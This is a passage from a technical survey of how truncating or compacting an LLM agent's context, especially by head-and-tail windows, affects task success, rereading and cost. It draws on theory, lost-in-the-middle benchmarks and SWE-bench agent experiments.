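Recovering lost records also uses space in the window. Reopening a file adds a tool call and a result, which push the two oldest messages out of the tail. If the agent reopens ten files one at a time, it replaces the whole 20-message tail. *OptiMAS* (2026), a system for improving teams of agents, drops old messages and then adds a notice advising against rereading large files unless necessary.

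*OptiMAS* justifies dropping old messages on the grounds that later actions are more likely to have superseded them. This argument works well for test logs and file contents, which go out of date when the agent reruns the tests or edits the file. It doesn't work for a prohibition, which remains in force until the user lifts it.

Some software therefore shortens some types of record and not others. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shortens only older tool results, so it would keep the user's ban in message 12 however far back it was. When Tang and colleagues prepared their logs for analysis, they similarly cut long agent turns to equal parts from the beginning and end, but kept every user message in full because those messages showed what the developer wanted.

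Sorting by type is only an approximation. A tool result can be unrecoverable, such as a temporary password that a command prints once or an error that does not recur. If a harness stores a refusal as the result of the blocked tool call, a rule that shortens tool results could also remove the refusal.

Developers can also make a record recoverable by writing it down. According to *Programming by Chat*, some developers had the assistant create planning documents to record intentions and progress. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) keeps a working-memory note in its prompt, which is its only long-term memory once older messages are gone. The ban on the billing module would survive if the note included it.

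### What labeled reasoning traces contain

No comparable labels exist for the middles of agent transcripts, but Hwang, Yun and colleagues (*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, 2026) labeled parts of long reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. They took 30 traces of more than 300 steps from each of two training datasets, and labeled the first 12 steps of each trace, 12 random steps from the middle and the last 12. Three language models judged each step, and a label counted if at least two agreed.

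| Dataset and part | Planning | Deduction | Verification | Backtracking | Reformulation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1, early | 33% | 44% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| s1K-1.1, middle | 11% | 54% | 9% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| s1K-1.1, late | 6% | 31% | 12% | 13% | 5% | 30% |
| OpenThoughts3, early | 49% | 23% | 2% | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| OpenThoughts3, middle | 26% | 39% | 7% | 13% | 8% | 1% |
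| OpenThoughts3, late | 10% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 7% | 28% |

Planning is most common at the start, and conclusions appear almost only at the end. Deduction is the largest category in the middle. Backtracking is also frequent there, but in s1K-1.1 it is hardly more frequent than at the end. With 360 steps in each row, a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful. Hwang and colleagues suggest that much of the middle consists of attempts that the model later revises or abandons, but they add that the labels do not show whether any particular step is redundant.

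The researchers also had two models write out their full reasoning, then removed between 25% and 75% of it from the center before the models gave their answers. Average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science hardly changed. One model scored 65.78% with the full trace and between 65.74% and 65.81% with the cuts. The other scored 74.20% with the full trace and at least 74.16% with the cuts.

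This result probably depends largely on when the cut is made. By the end of the trace, the model has often written down its conclusion, and the cut preserves it. But an agent's harness cuts the transcript mid-task, when the tail may not contain a conclusion.

A reasoning trace is only a rough guide to an agent transcript for other reasons too. A trace starts from a self-contained problem, so a model that loses a deduction can often work it out again from the question. An agent's transcript keeps taking in new information, and the agent could not deduce the ban in message 12 from message 2. Losing the record of an abandoned attempt also wastes more time if the agent must rerun a long test suite to find out again that the attempt fails.

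Baumann and colleagues describe a pattern in which the agent reads first and edits later, but this pattern covers the work after one user request. In a session with several requests, the agent repeats the pattern, so the middle of the session contains the beginnings and ends of earlier pieces of work. Tang and colleagues found a median of five user messages in the Claude Code sessions they collected and three in those from code editors, so even typical sessions contain more than a single problem and its solution.

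### Compaction as a game

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information a shortened context must contain for the agent to answer later questions from it. The paper treats the history as a set of items $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_N\}$, which could be whole messages or single facts. Each item has a size $s(x_i)$, and the shortened context has a budget $B$.

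In the Context Selection Game, a selector sees all the items and chooses a subset $S$ to keep, with

$$\sum_{x_i \in S} s(x_i) \le B.$$

The selector must choose which items to keep before the question $q$ arrives, so it can't use the question to decide. A function $v_q(S)$ scores from 0 to 1 how well the kept items $S$ answer the question, and the error is $1 - v_q(S)$.

The Context Generation Game allows any message of length $B$, including a newly written summary. A condenser turns the items into a message, and an interpreter answers the question from that message alone. In an agent that summarizes, the condenser is the call that writes the summary and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

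If the questions follow a known distribution, the relevant error is the average. If an adversary chooses the history and the question without seeing what the selector kept, it is the error on the worst input.

The main theorem equates generation with a standard problem in communication theory. One person, Alice, knows the items. Another, Bob, knows only the question. Alice may send Bob one message, and he cannot reply. The shortest message that lets Bob answer with error at most $\varepsilon$ is the one-way communication complexity, $R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}$. The theorem states that

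$$B_{\min}(\varepsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof is short because the condenser does exactly what Alice does and the interpreter does what Bob does. It is useful because known limits on communication then apply to compaction. Selection corresponds to a restricted version of the communication problem, in which Alice's message may only identify a subset of the items.

This restriction can require much more space. Suppose there are $n$ possible items, each $\log_2 n$ bits long, where $n$ is a power of two, and the history contains an unknown subset of them. A generated message can record which items are present using one bit per possible item, or $n$ bits in all. A selector can only keep items that are present, so to distinguish every possible subset without error, it must keep all $n$ items when all are present, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. With 1,024 possible items,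 generation needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240.

### What the games imply for a fixed cut

Tirmazi and colleagues classify one of OpenAI's older truncation modes, which drops middle messages to fit a token budget, as selection by message. A head-and-tail window is a narrower case, because $S$ contains the same positions regardless of the messages' content.

Its average error is easy to write down if all messages are the same size and each question depends on exactly one of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the next question needs message $i$. Then

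$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=h+1}^{n-m} p_i,$$

which is the total probability of the missing positions. Among rules that use position alone and keep the same number of messages, a head-and-tail window is the best possible if no message in the middle is more likely to be needed than one at either end. That may be roughly true on average. But a selector that reads the messages can use more information. The average message 12 may have a small $p_i$, while a message 12 that begins "do not touch" has a much larger one.

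Even a small risk at each step can add up. If each step had a 10% chance of needing something from the middle, and the steps were independent, an agent would have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps without needing anything from it. Real steps are not independent, but one successful step after a cut is still weak evidence that a long session will go well.

The fixed rule has a 100% error rate against the adversary, because a question about message 12 always fails. A rule that kept 22 of the 60 messages at random would fail on any given question 63% of the time, and no selection rule could guarantee better. Reading the messages helps only when their content predicts whether the agent will need them, so it doesn't help against an adversary who can ask about anything. The prediction is fairly easy for a user's prohibitions but close to impossible for one of thousands of file names.

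This also limits what summaries can do. Tirmazi and colleagues put a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. Their instructions explained that the model would later have to answer only whether a given address had been on the list. After compaction, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of questions wrongly in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits built for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time if it were the same size as the summary.

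A head-and-tail cut would have done no better than the summary. Only about 29 addresses fit in the budget of about 14,000 bits, so the model would have missed nearly all the others and answered about half the questions wrong. Tirmazi and colleagues stress that they tested one service on one artificial task. Their theory also shows only that a message of a certain length could carry enough information, not that a language model could write or read it.

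The theory covers a single compaction, which is the most favorable case for agents that summarize, because each new summary is based on the previous one and can only lose more. Summarizing the full history every time would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. AutoGen's head-and-tail class makes a fresh cut from the stored history at every call for almost no money, so its errors do not build on each other in this way, although the middle it drops keeps growing.

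The interpreter in these games also has no tools. In one of the paper's examples, an agent lists the outside packages a project depends on and must later say whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. Without tools, it can answer every such question correctly only if the shortened context is about as long as the full list of dependencies. But a real agent can scan the project again, so it doesn't need to keep the list in its context. The theory's limits are most restrictive for records found only in the conversation, such as the ban on the billing module.

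## Experiments that remove the middle of a fixed prompt

In theory, a fixed cut fails whenever the agent needs something from the missing part. Researchers can most easily measure how much accuracy real models lose this way on fixed prompts, where the model reads one text and gives one answer without tools. They can move or delete one passage and leave everything else unchanged.

### Lost in the middle

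The best-known experiment of this kind moved text rather than deleting it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in between. Position alone could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages, when it relied only on its training.

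The same models had to find a value in a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair was, but most of the others struggled when it was in the middle. Stating the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it brought every model close to perfect. For one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the worst result with 300 pairs rose from 45.6% to 100%. These models process text in order, so a question at the end can't affect how they process the list before it. But repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

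Those models date from 2023, and the effect has since largely disappeared on simple lookups. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals into the script of the TV series *Friends* and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. The model answered every question correctly at all seven lengths tested, the longest of which filled 92% of its million-token window. None of the snippets contradicted or resembled another. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) varied the length of the text but not the position of the evidence. At a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on questions that needed one fact and 93% on those that needed two, while GPT-5 scored 94% and 81%.

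Other recent tests still find that models do worse with information in the middle of a prompt. The BABILong benchmark scatters short factual sentences through the text of books. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model with a restricted set of possible outputs, on the benchmark's simplest task at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

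The surrounding text seems to matter a great deal. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task itself, a school mathematics problem, from the end of the prompt to the middle. They surrounded it with other mathematics problems, either solved or unanswered. For four recent models and prompts of 8,000 tokens, accuracy changed by these percentage points compared with having the task at the end:

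| Model | Among solved problems | Among unanswered problems | Among unanswered problems, with a second copy of the task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −32 | −4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | −36 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −56 | 0 |

Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers with the task in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% with the task at the end. When unrelated prose replaced the surrounding problems, the older models lost almost no accuracy at this length. This fits the view, discussed earlier, that near-copies of the evidence do more harm than length. The models may therefore have been answering the wrong question, which is a different failure from overlooking a fact.

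The middle is not always the weakest part of a prompt. *HELMET* (2024) found that on long inputs, models often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in large models reading natural text, the end is usually stronger than the start. On the multilingual benchmark *MGAL* (2026), accuracy is lowest in the middle for tasks on words and paragraphs but highest there for restoring a missing sentence, probably because models can match surface cues. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules that more closely resemble a user's constraints. It placed them at five positions in the files that developers write to instruct coding agents and detected no effect of position, though it could have missed a small one.

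### Hard to use, but still needed

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, rejects some researchers' inference from the U-shaped curve that the middle is the right part to drop, because text that a model uses poorly may still contain the answer. Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages nearer the start or retrieving fewer passages, not dropping the middle. Both suggestions require some judgment about what is relevant.

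Jev still answered correctly about four times in five with the supporting sentence in the worst position. If a harness deleted that sentence, Jev would have to guess among the possible answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's result in 2023 is better evidence for deletion, since that model sometimes did worse with the passages than without them. But it could fall back on facts it had learned in training, and those wouldn't include a particular user's instruction not to touch the billing module.

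Explanations of the curve don't justify removing the middle either. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the curve from the architecture and argues that it is present before any training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the original study, attributes the curve to the mix of short-range and long-range retrieval that training data requires, rather than to a real loss of information. If either is right, better training could let models use more of the middle, but only if the harness hasn't removed it.

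Benchmark designers also cut out the middle of long inputs so that models with small windows can take the test. When an input is too long for a model, *LongBench* (2023) keeps half of the allowed length from each end, because the instruction or the question may be there. *∞Bench* (2024) does the same, and states its assumption that key information is usually at the start or end. The cut may remove the evidence for the answer.

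*LooGLE v2* (2025) kept the beginning and end of long documents from law, finance, computer games and programming, and varied how much of the middle the model received. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 16.04 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 24.16 with 128,000, so even a weak model was using some information from the middle.

For the financial questions, *LooGLE v2* also replaced the full reports with only the values and formulas needed for the answer. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.75% to 93.25% for GPT-4.1. Removing irrelevant text can't explain the whole gain, because the formulas gave the model part of the solution. Still, shortening the prompt raised scores when someone had selected the relevant parts, whereas cutting by position had lowered them.

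### The same prompts, shortened in two ways

Arjmandi's experiment separates these two effects on the same prompts. It also applies the head-and-tail rule exactly. If a prompt $x$ has length $L$ and the experimenter keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of it, the shortened version is

$$x_{\alpha} = \text{head}\big(x, \lfloor \alpha L/2 \rfloor\big) \,\Vert\, \text{tail}\big(x, \lceil \alpha L/2 \rceil\big),$$

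where $\Vert$ means that the second piece follows directly after the first. At $\alpha = 0.25$, a prompt of 40,000 tokens shrinks to its first 5,000 and last 5,000. The experiment used fractions of 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%.

Under the comparison rule, which Arjmandi calls distractor-aware truncation, the experimenter first identifies everything the answer depends on, then removes only other text to reach the same target length. What this means depends on the benchmark:

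| Benchmark | Task | Samples | What the comparison rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Answer questions about people, objects and places from facts scattered through books | 240 | Every factual sentence |
| GraphWalks | Follow links from a starting point for a set number of steps and list the points reached | 50 | Every link that leaves a point within reach |
| MRCR v2 | Reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation in which the user made the same request several times | 50 | The repeated requests, the replies to them, the opening and the final question |
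| Oolong | Find the most or least common label in a long list | 110 | Nothing in particular, because every item counts |

Arjmandi ran all four tests on three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from smallest to largest), but only BABILong and GraphWalks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Arjmandi compared the score on each shortened prompt with the score on the full version of the same prompt, so that differences in difficulty between samples would not affect the comparison. Arjmandi then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size, to test whether they tended in one direction, and corrected the results for the large number of comparisons. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a target length of 25%. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after the correction.

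| Benchmark | Model | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Haiku 4.5 | −0.138* | +0.083* |
| BABILong | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175* | +0.104* |
| BABILong | Opus 4.7 | −0.433* | +0.008 |
| BABILong | GPT-5.5 | −0.613* | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks | Haiku 4.5 | −0.352* | +0.083 |
| GraphWalks | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.427* | 0.000 |
| GraphWalks | Opus 4.7 | −0.407* | −0.041 |
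| GraphWalks | GPT-5.5 | −0.397* | +0.040 |
| MRCR v2 | Haiku 4.5 | −0.088 | +0.198 |
| MRCR v2 | Sonnet 4.6 | −0.655* | −0.112* |
| MRCR v2 | Opus 4.7 | −0.565* | −0.060 |
| Oolong | Haiku 4.5 | −0.055 | −0.045 |
| Oolong | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| Oolong | Opus 4.7 | −0.045 | +0.027 |

Smaller cuts also lowered scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.921 on the full BABILong prompts, 0.700 with three quarters of the text, 0.537 with half and 0.308 with a quarter.

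On BABILong the strongest model lost the most points, mainly because it started from the highest score. Haiku started at only 0.196. As a share of the full-prompt score, the losses on BABILong range from 53% to 70%, and on GraphWalks all four models lost about 60%. If models keep improving at using the middle of long prompts, deleting it will therefore lower their scores by more points.

### Missing evidence explains most of the loss

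Arjmandi also counted how often the relevant text survived when the middle was removed. In MRCR v2, the wanted request and reply survived in 74%, 52% and 26% of samples as the fraction kept fell from 75% to 50% to 25%. These rates nearly match the previous section's calculation for a single record at a random position. In GraphWalks, the remaining links were enough to work out the correct answer in 26% of samples at the shortest length.

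The BABILong figure is the most striking, but it needs careful interpretation because each answer depends on only one, two or three of the factual sentences in the prompt. The full set of these sentences survived in only 0.8% of samples at 25% and 7.9% at 75%, yet GPT-5.5 still scored 0.700 at 75%. Nearly every prompt had lost some facts, but many still contained enough to answer the question.

The two rules did not always produce prompts of the same length, either. A quarter of the BABILong samples have no filler, so the comparison rule removed nothing from them, while the head-and-tail rule still deleted three quarters of the facts. In one such group, Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.90 to 0.10 under the head-and-tail rule and stayed at 0.90 under the comparison rule. Including these samples exaggerates the contrast in the averages.

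The longest prompts, of about 32,000 tokens, are a fairer test because they consist mostly of filler. On the simplest task at this length, removing the middle lowered Opus 4.7's score from 0.95 to 0.30, while removing only filler lowered it from 1.00 to 0.95. With 20 samples in each condition, a drop of 0.05 is one wrong answer. Removing filler shortened the prompt just as much but kept the facts, so the shorter length did not cause the large drop.

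### How much clutter costs

Removing irrelevant text raised scores much less than removing evidence lowered them, and the gains were significant only for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on BABILong. Haiku scored 0.196 on the full prompts, 0.200 with three quarters or half of the text, and 0.279 with a quarter, so nearly all of its gain came from the largest cut. Arjmandi thinks the larger models did not gain because they were already at their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, which scored over 0.9. But Opus 4.7 scored about 0.72 and had plenty of room to improve, so irrelevant text probably wasn't limiting its score.

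Small open models may gain more from a shorter prompt. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared how three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters performed when given the evidence alone and when they had to find it in a full context. It varied the length of the context, the similarity of the irrelevant text and the position of the evidence. When the evidence was early or in the middle, the models recovered little of the advantage they got from seeing it alone. They did best when it was in the last tenth of the context. A shorter prompt with the right contents could therefore help models like these considerably, but a long head might be of limited use.

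### Results that do not fit

Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.112 on MRCR v2 even though the comparison rule kept every passage that Arjmandi had identified as relevant. The loss is significant, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 0.193. Arjmandi attributes it to conversational context in the deleted turns that was not covered by the definition of relevance, but the experiment did not test this. MRCR v2 is the only one of the four benchmarks made of conversations, so it is the closest to an agent's transcript. If this explanation is right, even someone who knows which reply the model will need may delete other turns that help the model find it.

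Haiku 4.5 is an exception in the other direction. It did not lose significantly on MRCR v2 when the middle was removed, and its gain of 0.198 under the comparison rule was not significant either. Both results are weak evidence because there were 50 samples and the scores varied widely.

Oolong is a negative control, a test on which the comparison rule should have no advantage because no item is irrelevant. None of the six changes was significant. Arjmandi writes that removing items damages accuracy however one does it, but these results do not show that. The correct answer was recalculated from the remaining items after each cut, so a model could still score full marks on a shortened list. The results therefore suggest that shortening the prompt did not in itself help or hurt the models much at this kind of counting.

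Even at 25%, the shortened list had the same correct answer as the full list in 73% of samples. The most common label in a long list is often also the most common at its two ends. An agent that needs only a general impression of the middle, such as which error appears most often in a log, may lose little from a cut that would make it fail if it needed one particular line.

### From fixed prompts to agents

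These experiments show that models need the middle of a prompt when it contains the evidence. The benchmarks largely guarantee that it does, by scattering facts through the text or putting them at random positions. The recorded sessions in the previous section suggest that agents more often need recent material, which the tail would contain. The experiments also keep equal amounts of head and tail, whereas a small head and a large tail suit a whole session. For both reasons, the drop of 0.433 doesn't estimate how often an agent would fail.

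No harness could use the comparison rule as it stands, because the rule requires knowing the answer or how to find it. The MRCR v2 dataset marks which message the model must reproduce. In GraphWalks, choosing which links to keep requires doing the same search that the model must do. Arjmandi treats the rule as an upper limit on what a perfect retrieval system could achieve, not as a method for developers.

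The tasks are also synthetic and in English, and the median prompt was about 7,000 tokens for BABILong, 50,000 for MRCR v2 and 68,000 for GraphWalks. Full sessions in today's largest windows can be many times longer.

Fixed prompts are partly easier than an agent's work because the question always survives the cut. A model that has lost the facts about Mary is still asked where Mary is, but an agent gets no such cue when a ban is cut from its context. The tests are also harder in one way, because Arjmandi's models had a single call and could not look anything up again.

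## Experiments that delete old turns while an agent works

Unlike the models in the fixed-prompt experiments, an agent can often look up deleted information, so a harmful deletion may cause extra work before it causes failure. Researchers can observe this only by deleting parts of the transcript while the agent works and following the run to its end.

### Removing every turn older than two

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted old turns while two coding agents worked on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. For each task, the agent has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. Mini-SWE-agent can only run shell commands, while Trae agent also has a file viewer and an editor. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, and could take up to 200 turns per task.

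The experimenters varied four things:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to delete | The model's reasoning, the tool results, or both together with the tool call |
| In what pieces | Everything of that kind from randomly chosen turns, or random tokens from every turn |
| How much | 25%, 50% or 75%, and also 100% for whole turns |
| When | After a delay of two turns, or before the next model call |

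These choices give 42 settings. With two agents and 100 tasks, that makes 8,400 runs. Another 1,000 runs without any deletion provided the baseline.

One setting is close to a head-and-tail window. It keeps the last two turns and replaces each older turn entirely with a one-line note. The system prompt and task description come before the first turn, so they also stay in the prompt. In AutoGen's terms, this is roughly a head that contains the task and a tail of four messages, although AutoGen inserts a single count of skipped messages instead of a note for each missing turn.

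SWE-bench tasks have no further messages from a user. The missing middle contained only the agent's own work, so the results don't show what happens when an agent loses a later instruction.

The table gives results for this setting and several milder ones, all with the two-turn delay. The first figure in each cell is for Mini-SWE-agent and the second for Trae agent. A re-fetch means the agent reads the same text again. The last two columns are multiples of the baseline.

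| Deleted from older turns | Tasks solved | Median run length | Re-fetch rate | Cost with prompt caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 / 74.6 | 31.5 / 42.5 turns | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All reasoning | 74 / 72 | +11% / −4% | 1.1 / 0.9 | 1.44 / 1.22 |
| All tool results | 69 / 70 | +19% / +73% | 1.6 / 4.6 | 1.20 / 1.67 |
| Half of the turns, whole | 74 / 72 | +3% / +27% | 1.3 / 2.5 | 1.03 / 1.31 |
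| Three quarters of the turns, whole | 70 / 69 | +25% / +92% | 1.7 / 4.0 | 1.31 / 1.74 |
| Every turn, whole | 59 / 43 | +98% / turn limit | 2.4 / 7.5 | 1.97 / 3.36 |

Mini-SWE-agent solved about 14 fewer tasks when every old turn was removed, and Trae agent solved about 32 fewer. Trae agent reached the 200-turn limit in 92 of its 100 runs. It still solved 43 tasks, so at least 35 of those 92 runs must have continued to the limit after producing a working patch. An agent probably has trouble detecting that it has finished when its earlier edits and test results are no longer in its context.

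Keeping the last two turns greatly increased the number of tasks the agents solved. When the experimenters removed each turn completely before the next call, the agents had the task but no tail. Mini-SWE-agent then solved two tasks, and Trae agent solved none because it kept listing the same folder until it reached the limit. With a tail of two turns, Mini-SWE-agent solved 59 tasks and Trae agent solved 43.

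In another setting, Mini-SWE-agent kept its reasoning and commands but never received a tool result, and it still solved 14 tasks. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on the issue descriptions or on fixes memorized in training, since the projects are public. If it used memorized fixes, the experiment understates how much the missing context would hurt an agent's performance on unfamiliar code.

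### Why milder deletion did so little harm

With the two-turn delay, 37 of the 42 evaluations (21 settings on two agents) showed no statistically significant loss of solved tasks, but each setting ran only once per task, so the experiment could easily miss a small loss. The 37 include Trae agent's drop from 74.6 to 69 when it lost three quarters of its turns. Runs became significantly longer in 21 of the 42 evaluations, all 21 of which deleted tool results. With all old tool results gone, Trae agent solved almost as many tasks as before, but 29 of its runs reached the turn limit.

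Deleting old reasoning had little effect. Across 14 evaluations, the number of solved tasks changed by between −5 and +4, and runs did not become significantly longer. One reason may be that reasoning takes up fewer tokens than tool results, so deleting the same percentage removes less text. The experiment did not separate the effect of the kind of text deleted from the effect of the amount.

The most useful comparison for head-and-tail windows is between the rows for reasoning, tool results and whole turns. Neither agent did significantly worse after losing all its old reasoning or all its old tool results, but both did much worse after losing the two together. The two kinds of text may partly substitute for each other. Suppose an agent reads a long file and writes that the bug is a rounding error in line 120. It can still use that conclusion if the file is deleted, or work it out again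 from the file if the conclusion is deleted. If both are deleted, it has to repeat the whole investigation.

Losing every old turn was also much worse than losing three quarters of them. The way the experimenters chose turns may explain part of this. Each turn faced one random draw, and a turn that survived stayed in the context for the rest of the run. If a turn has a probability $p$ of deletion, an agent needs on average

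$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

readings to obtain a copy of a file that lasts. That is two readings at 50% deletion and four at 75%. At 100%, no copy lasts, however often the agent reads the file. An agent that has to compare three files, and opens one per turn, can then never see all three at once. A head-and-tail window has the same limitation, although a longer tail lets the agent keep each copy for longer.

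The damage may also depend on the model and on which turns are exempt. AgentDiet, an earlier method by Xiao, Gao, Peng and Xiong, uses a second model to remove useless, redundant or outdated content from old turns. Its developers also tried deleting content without judging its usefulness. They used Trae agent, with the same 100 tasks and two-turn delay as the newer experiment. Removing 75% of the tokens at random reduced the number of solved tasks by one, and removing whole turns reduced it by seven, compared with 15 and 32 in the newer experiment. Runs in the AgentDiet experiment became only 13% to 14% longer.

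Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues list three differences that could account for the gap. AgentDiet left turns of 500 tokens or fewer unchanged, ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and stopped after 50 turns. The first difference could matter a lot, because many small edits and short commands would have stayed in context. The larger losses are therefore not a general estimate of the loss from a head-and-tail window, since the agents in that experiment had a very short tail and no old turn was exempt from deletion.

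One advantage of a head-and-tail window over deleting scattered tokens is that the surviving messages remain readable. Trae agent did worse when it lost random tokens from its old turns than when it lost the same share of whole turns. At 75% deletion, it solved 60 tasks with random tokens removed and 69 with whole turns removed. In some runs where tokens were deleted immediately, the agent mistook the remaining fragments for damage to the project and tried to repair it. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on compressing agents' prompts, tested methods that remove the tokens a language model predicts most easily. In an agent's transcript, these include the verbs, brackets and item names that make up its commands. Agents scored 0.05 or less in all 17 combinations of environment, model and method.

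### What agents read again

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted a reading as a re-fetch if at least 80% of its distinct lines had already appeared in an earlier reading. Without deletion, re-fetches made up 19% of Mini-SWE-agent's readings and 9% of Trae agent's. When every old turn was deleted, the rate rose to roughly 45% for Mini-SWE-agent (2.4 times as high) and roughly two thirds for Trae agent (7.5 times as high).

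The agents reread more often because they were trying to recover deleted text. The experimenters deleted turns at random, so they could compare deleted and surviving text within the same run. When they deleted a quarter of old turns, Trae agent reread 37% of the file texts it had lost but only 9% of those it still had. For Mini-SWE-agent the figures were 23% and 12%. A confused agent might reread everything more often, but these agents reread surviving text about as often as in the baseline.

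Even so, the agents never reread most of the deleted text. In the comparable settings with a two-turn delay, they reread between 17% and 37% of it. This supports the argument that much of the middle is old output the agent no longer needs. But it also means that a rule that ignores content will regularly remove text the agent needs, and the agent then has to use a turn to get it back.

The experimenters also measured how far back agents reach, using runs without deletion. The median distance between a reading and its re-fetch was six turns for Mini-SWE-agent and twelve for Trae agent. Edits depended on more recent text: the agents had last read the file a median of one and four turns earlier. From these distances we can see how much a longer tail would cover:

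| Tail | Edits whose last reading is in the tail | Re-fetches whose source is in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Two turns | 68% / 40% | 23% / 9% |
| Ten turns | 92% / 69% | 66% / 44% |

The 20-message tail in the gift-card session is ten turns long. A tail of that length would contain the text behind most edits but miss more than half of what Trae agent rereads. These percentages can't predict exactly how a longer tail would perform, because agents behave differently after a deletion. The agents in these runs also reread text that was still in their context, so rereading doesn't always mean they needed another copy.

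### Fewer tokens and higher bills

In these experiments, shortening the transcript saved space but not money. Agents used fewer tokens than in the baseline, by up to a third, in 31 of the 42 evaluations with the two-turn delay. If every input token had the same price, the estimated cost would have fallen in 26 evaluations, but only six of those savings were significant. When a cached token was priced at a tenth of a new one, no evaluation cost less than the baseline, and 26 cost significantly more.

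In the setting closest to a head-and-tail window, cost depends heavily on the pricing model. At a single input price, the cost was 0.98 times the baseline for Mini-SWE-agent and 1.12 times for Trae agent. With caching, it was 1.97 and 3.36 times. The agents also solved fewer tasks, so a rough calculation from these medians puts the cost per solved task at 2.4 and 5.8 times the baseline.

Part of the increase comes from lost cache discounts, because in this setting the program changed an old turn at nearly every call. The rest comes from longer runs. Without deletion, cached input accounted for about half of each agent's cost and output for about a third, so removing all the cached input without side effects would save at most about half. An agent that needs twice as many turns can easily cancel that saving.

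The cost figures are estimates because the experimenters ran the model on their own computers and applied a price list afterward. They did not test a cutoff that moves only occasionally.

### A head-and-tail cut at a threshold

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, compared deployed agents' methods for shortening the transcript, in nearly 35,000 runs of a version of Mini-SWE-agent. One method, which they call truncation, always keeps the system prompt and the task. When the transcript exceeds a threshold, the program removes the oldest about half of the history after the task. It cuts nothing more until the transcript exceeds the threshold again, so the result is a head-and-tail window whose tail grows between cuts.

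The table shows results for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs per task. Time and input cost are given as multiples of their values in the runs with full history.

| Model | Threshold in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with truncation | Time | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15,000 | 53.0% | 44.3% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 21,000 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
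| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13,000 | 41.0% | 38.3% | 1.04 | 0.78 |

The estimated input cost fell by 11% to 22%, again with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price. This supports the earlier calculation that cutting saves money only when the harness does it occasionally. The agents also lost fewer solved tasks than with a two-turn tail, and Devstral lost none. Qwen made fewer than two cuts per run on the tasks it solved, so it usually had much more than two turns in view.

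Truncation changed which tasks Qwen solved more than it changed Qwen's average score. Satish and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. By this measure, Qwen solved 53 tasks with full history and 42 with truncation, gaining three and losing 14. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times. When the harness cleared old tool results instead, Qwen's average score was 53.7%, no lower than with full history. As in the first experiment, the agent did better when it kept the record of its own steps.

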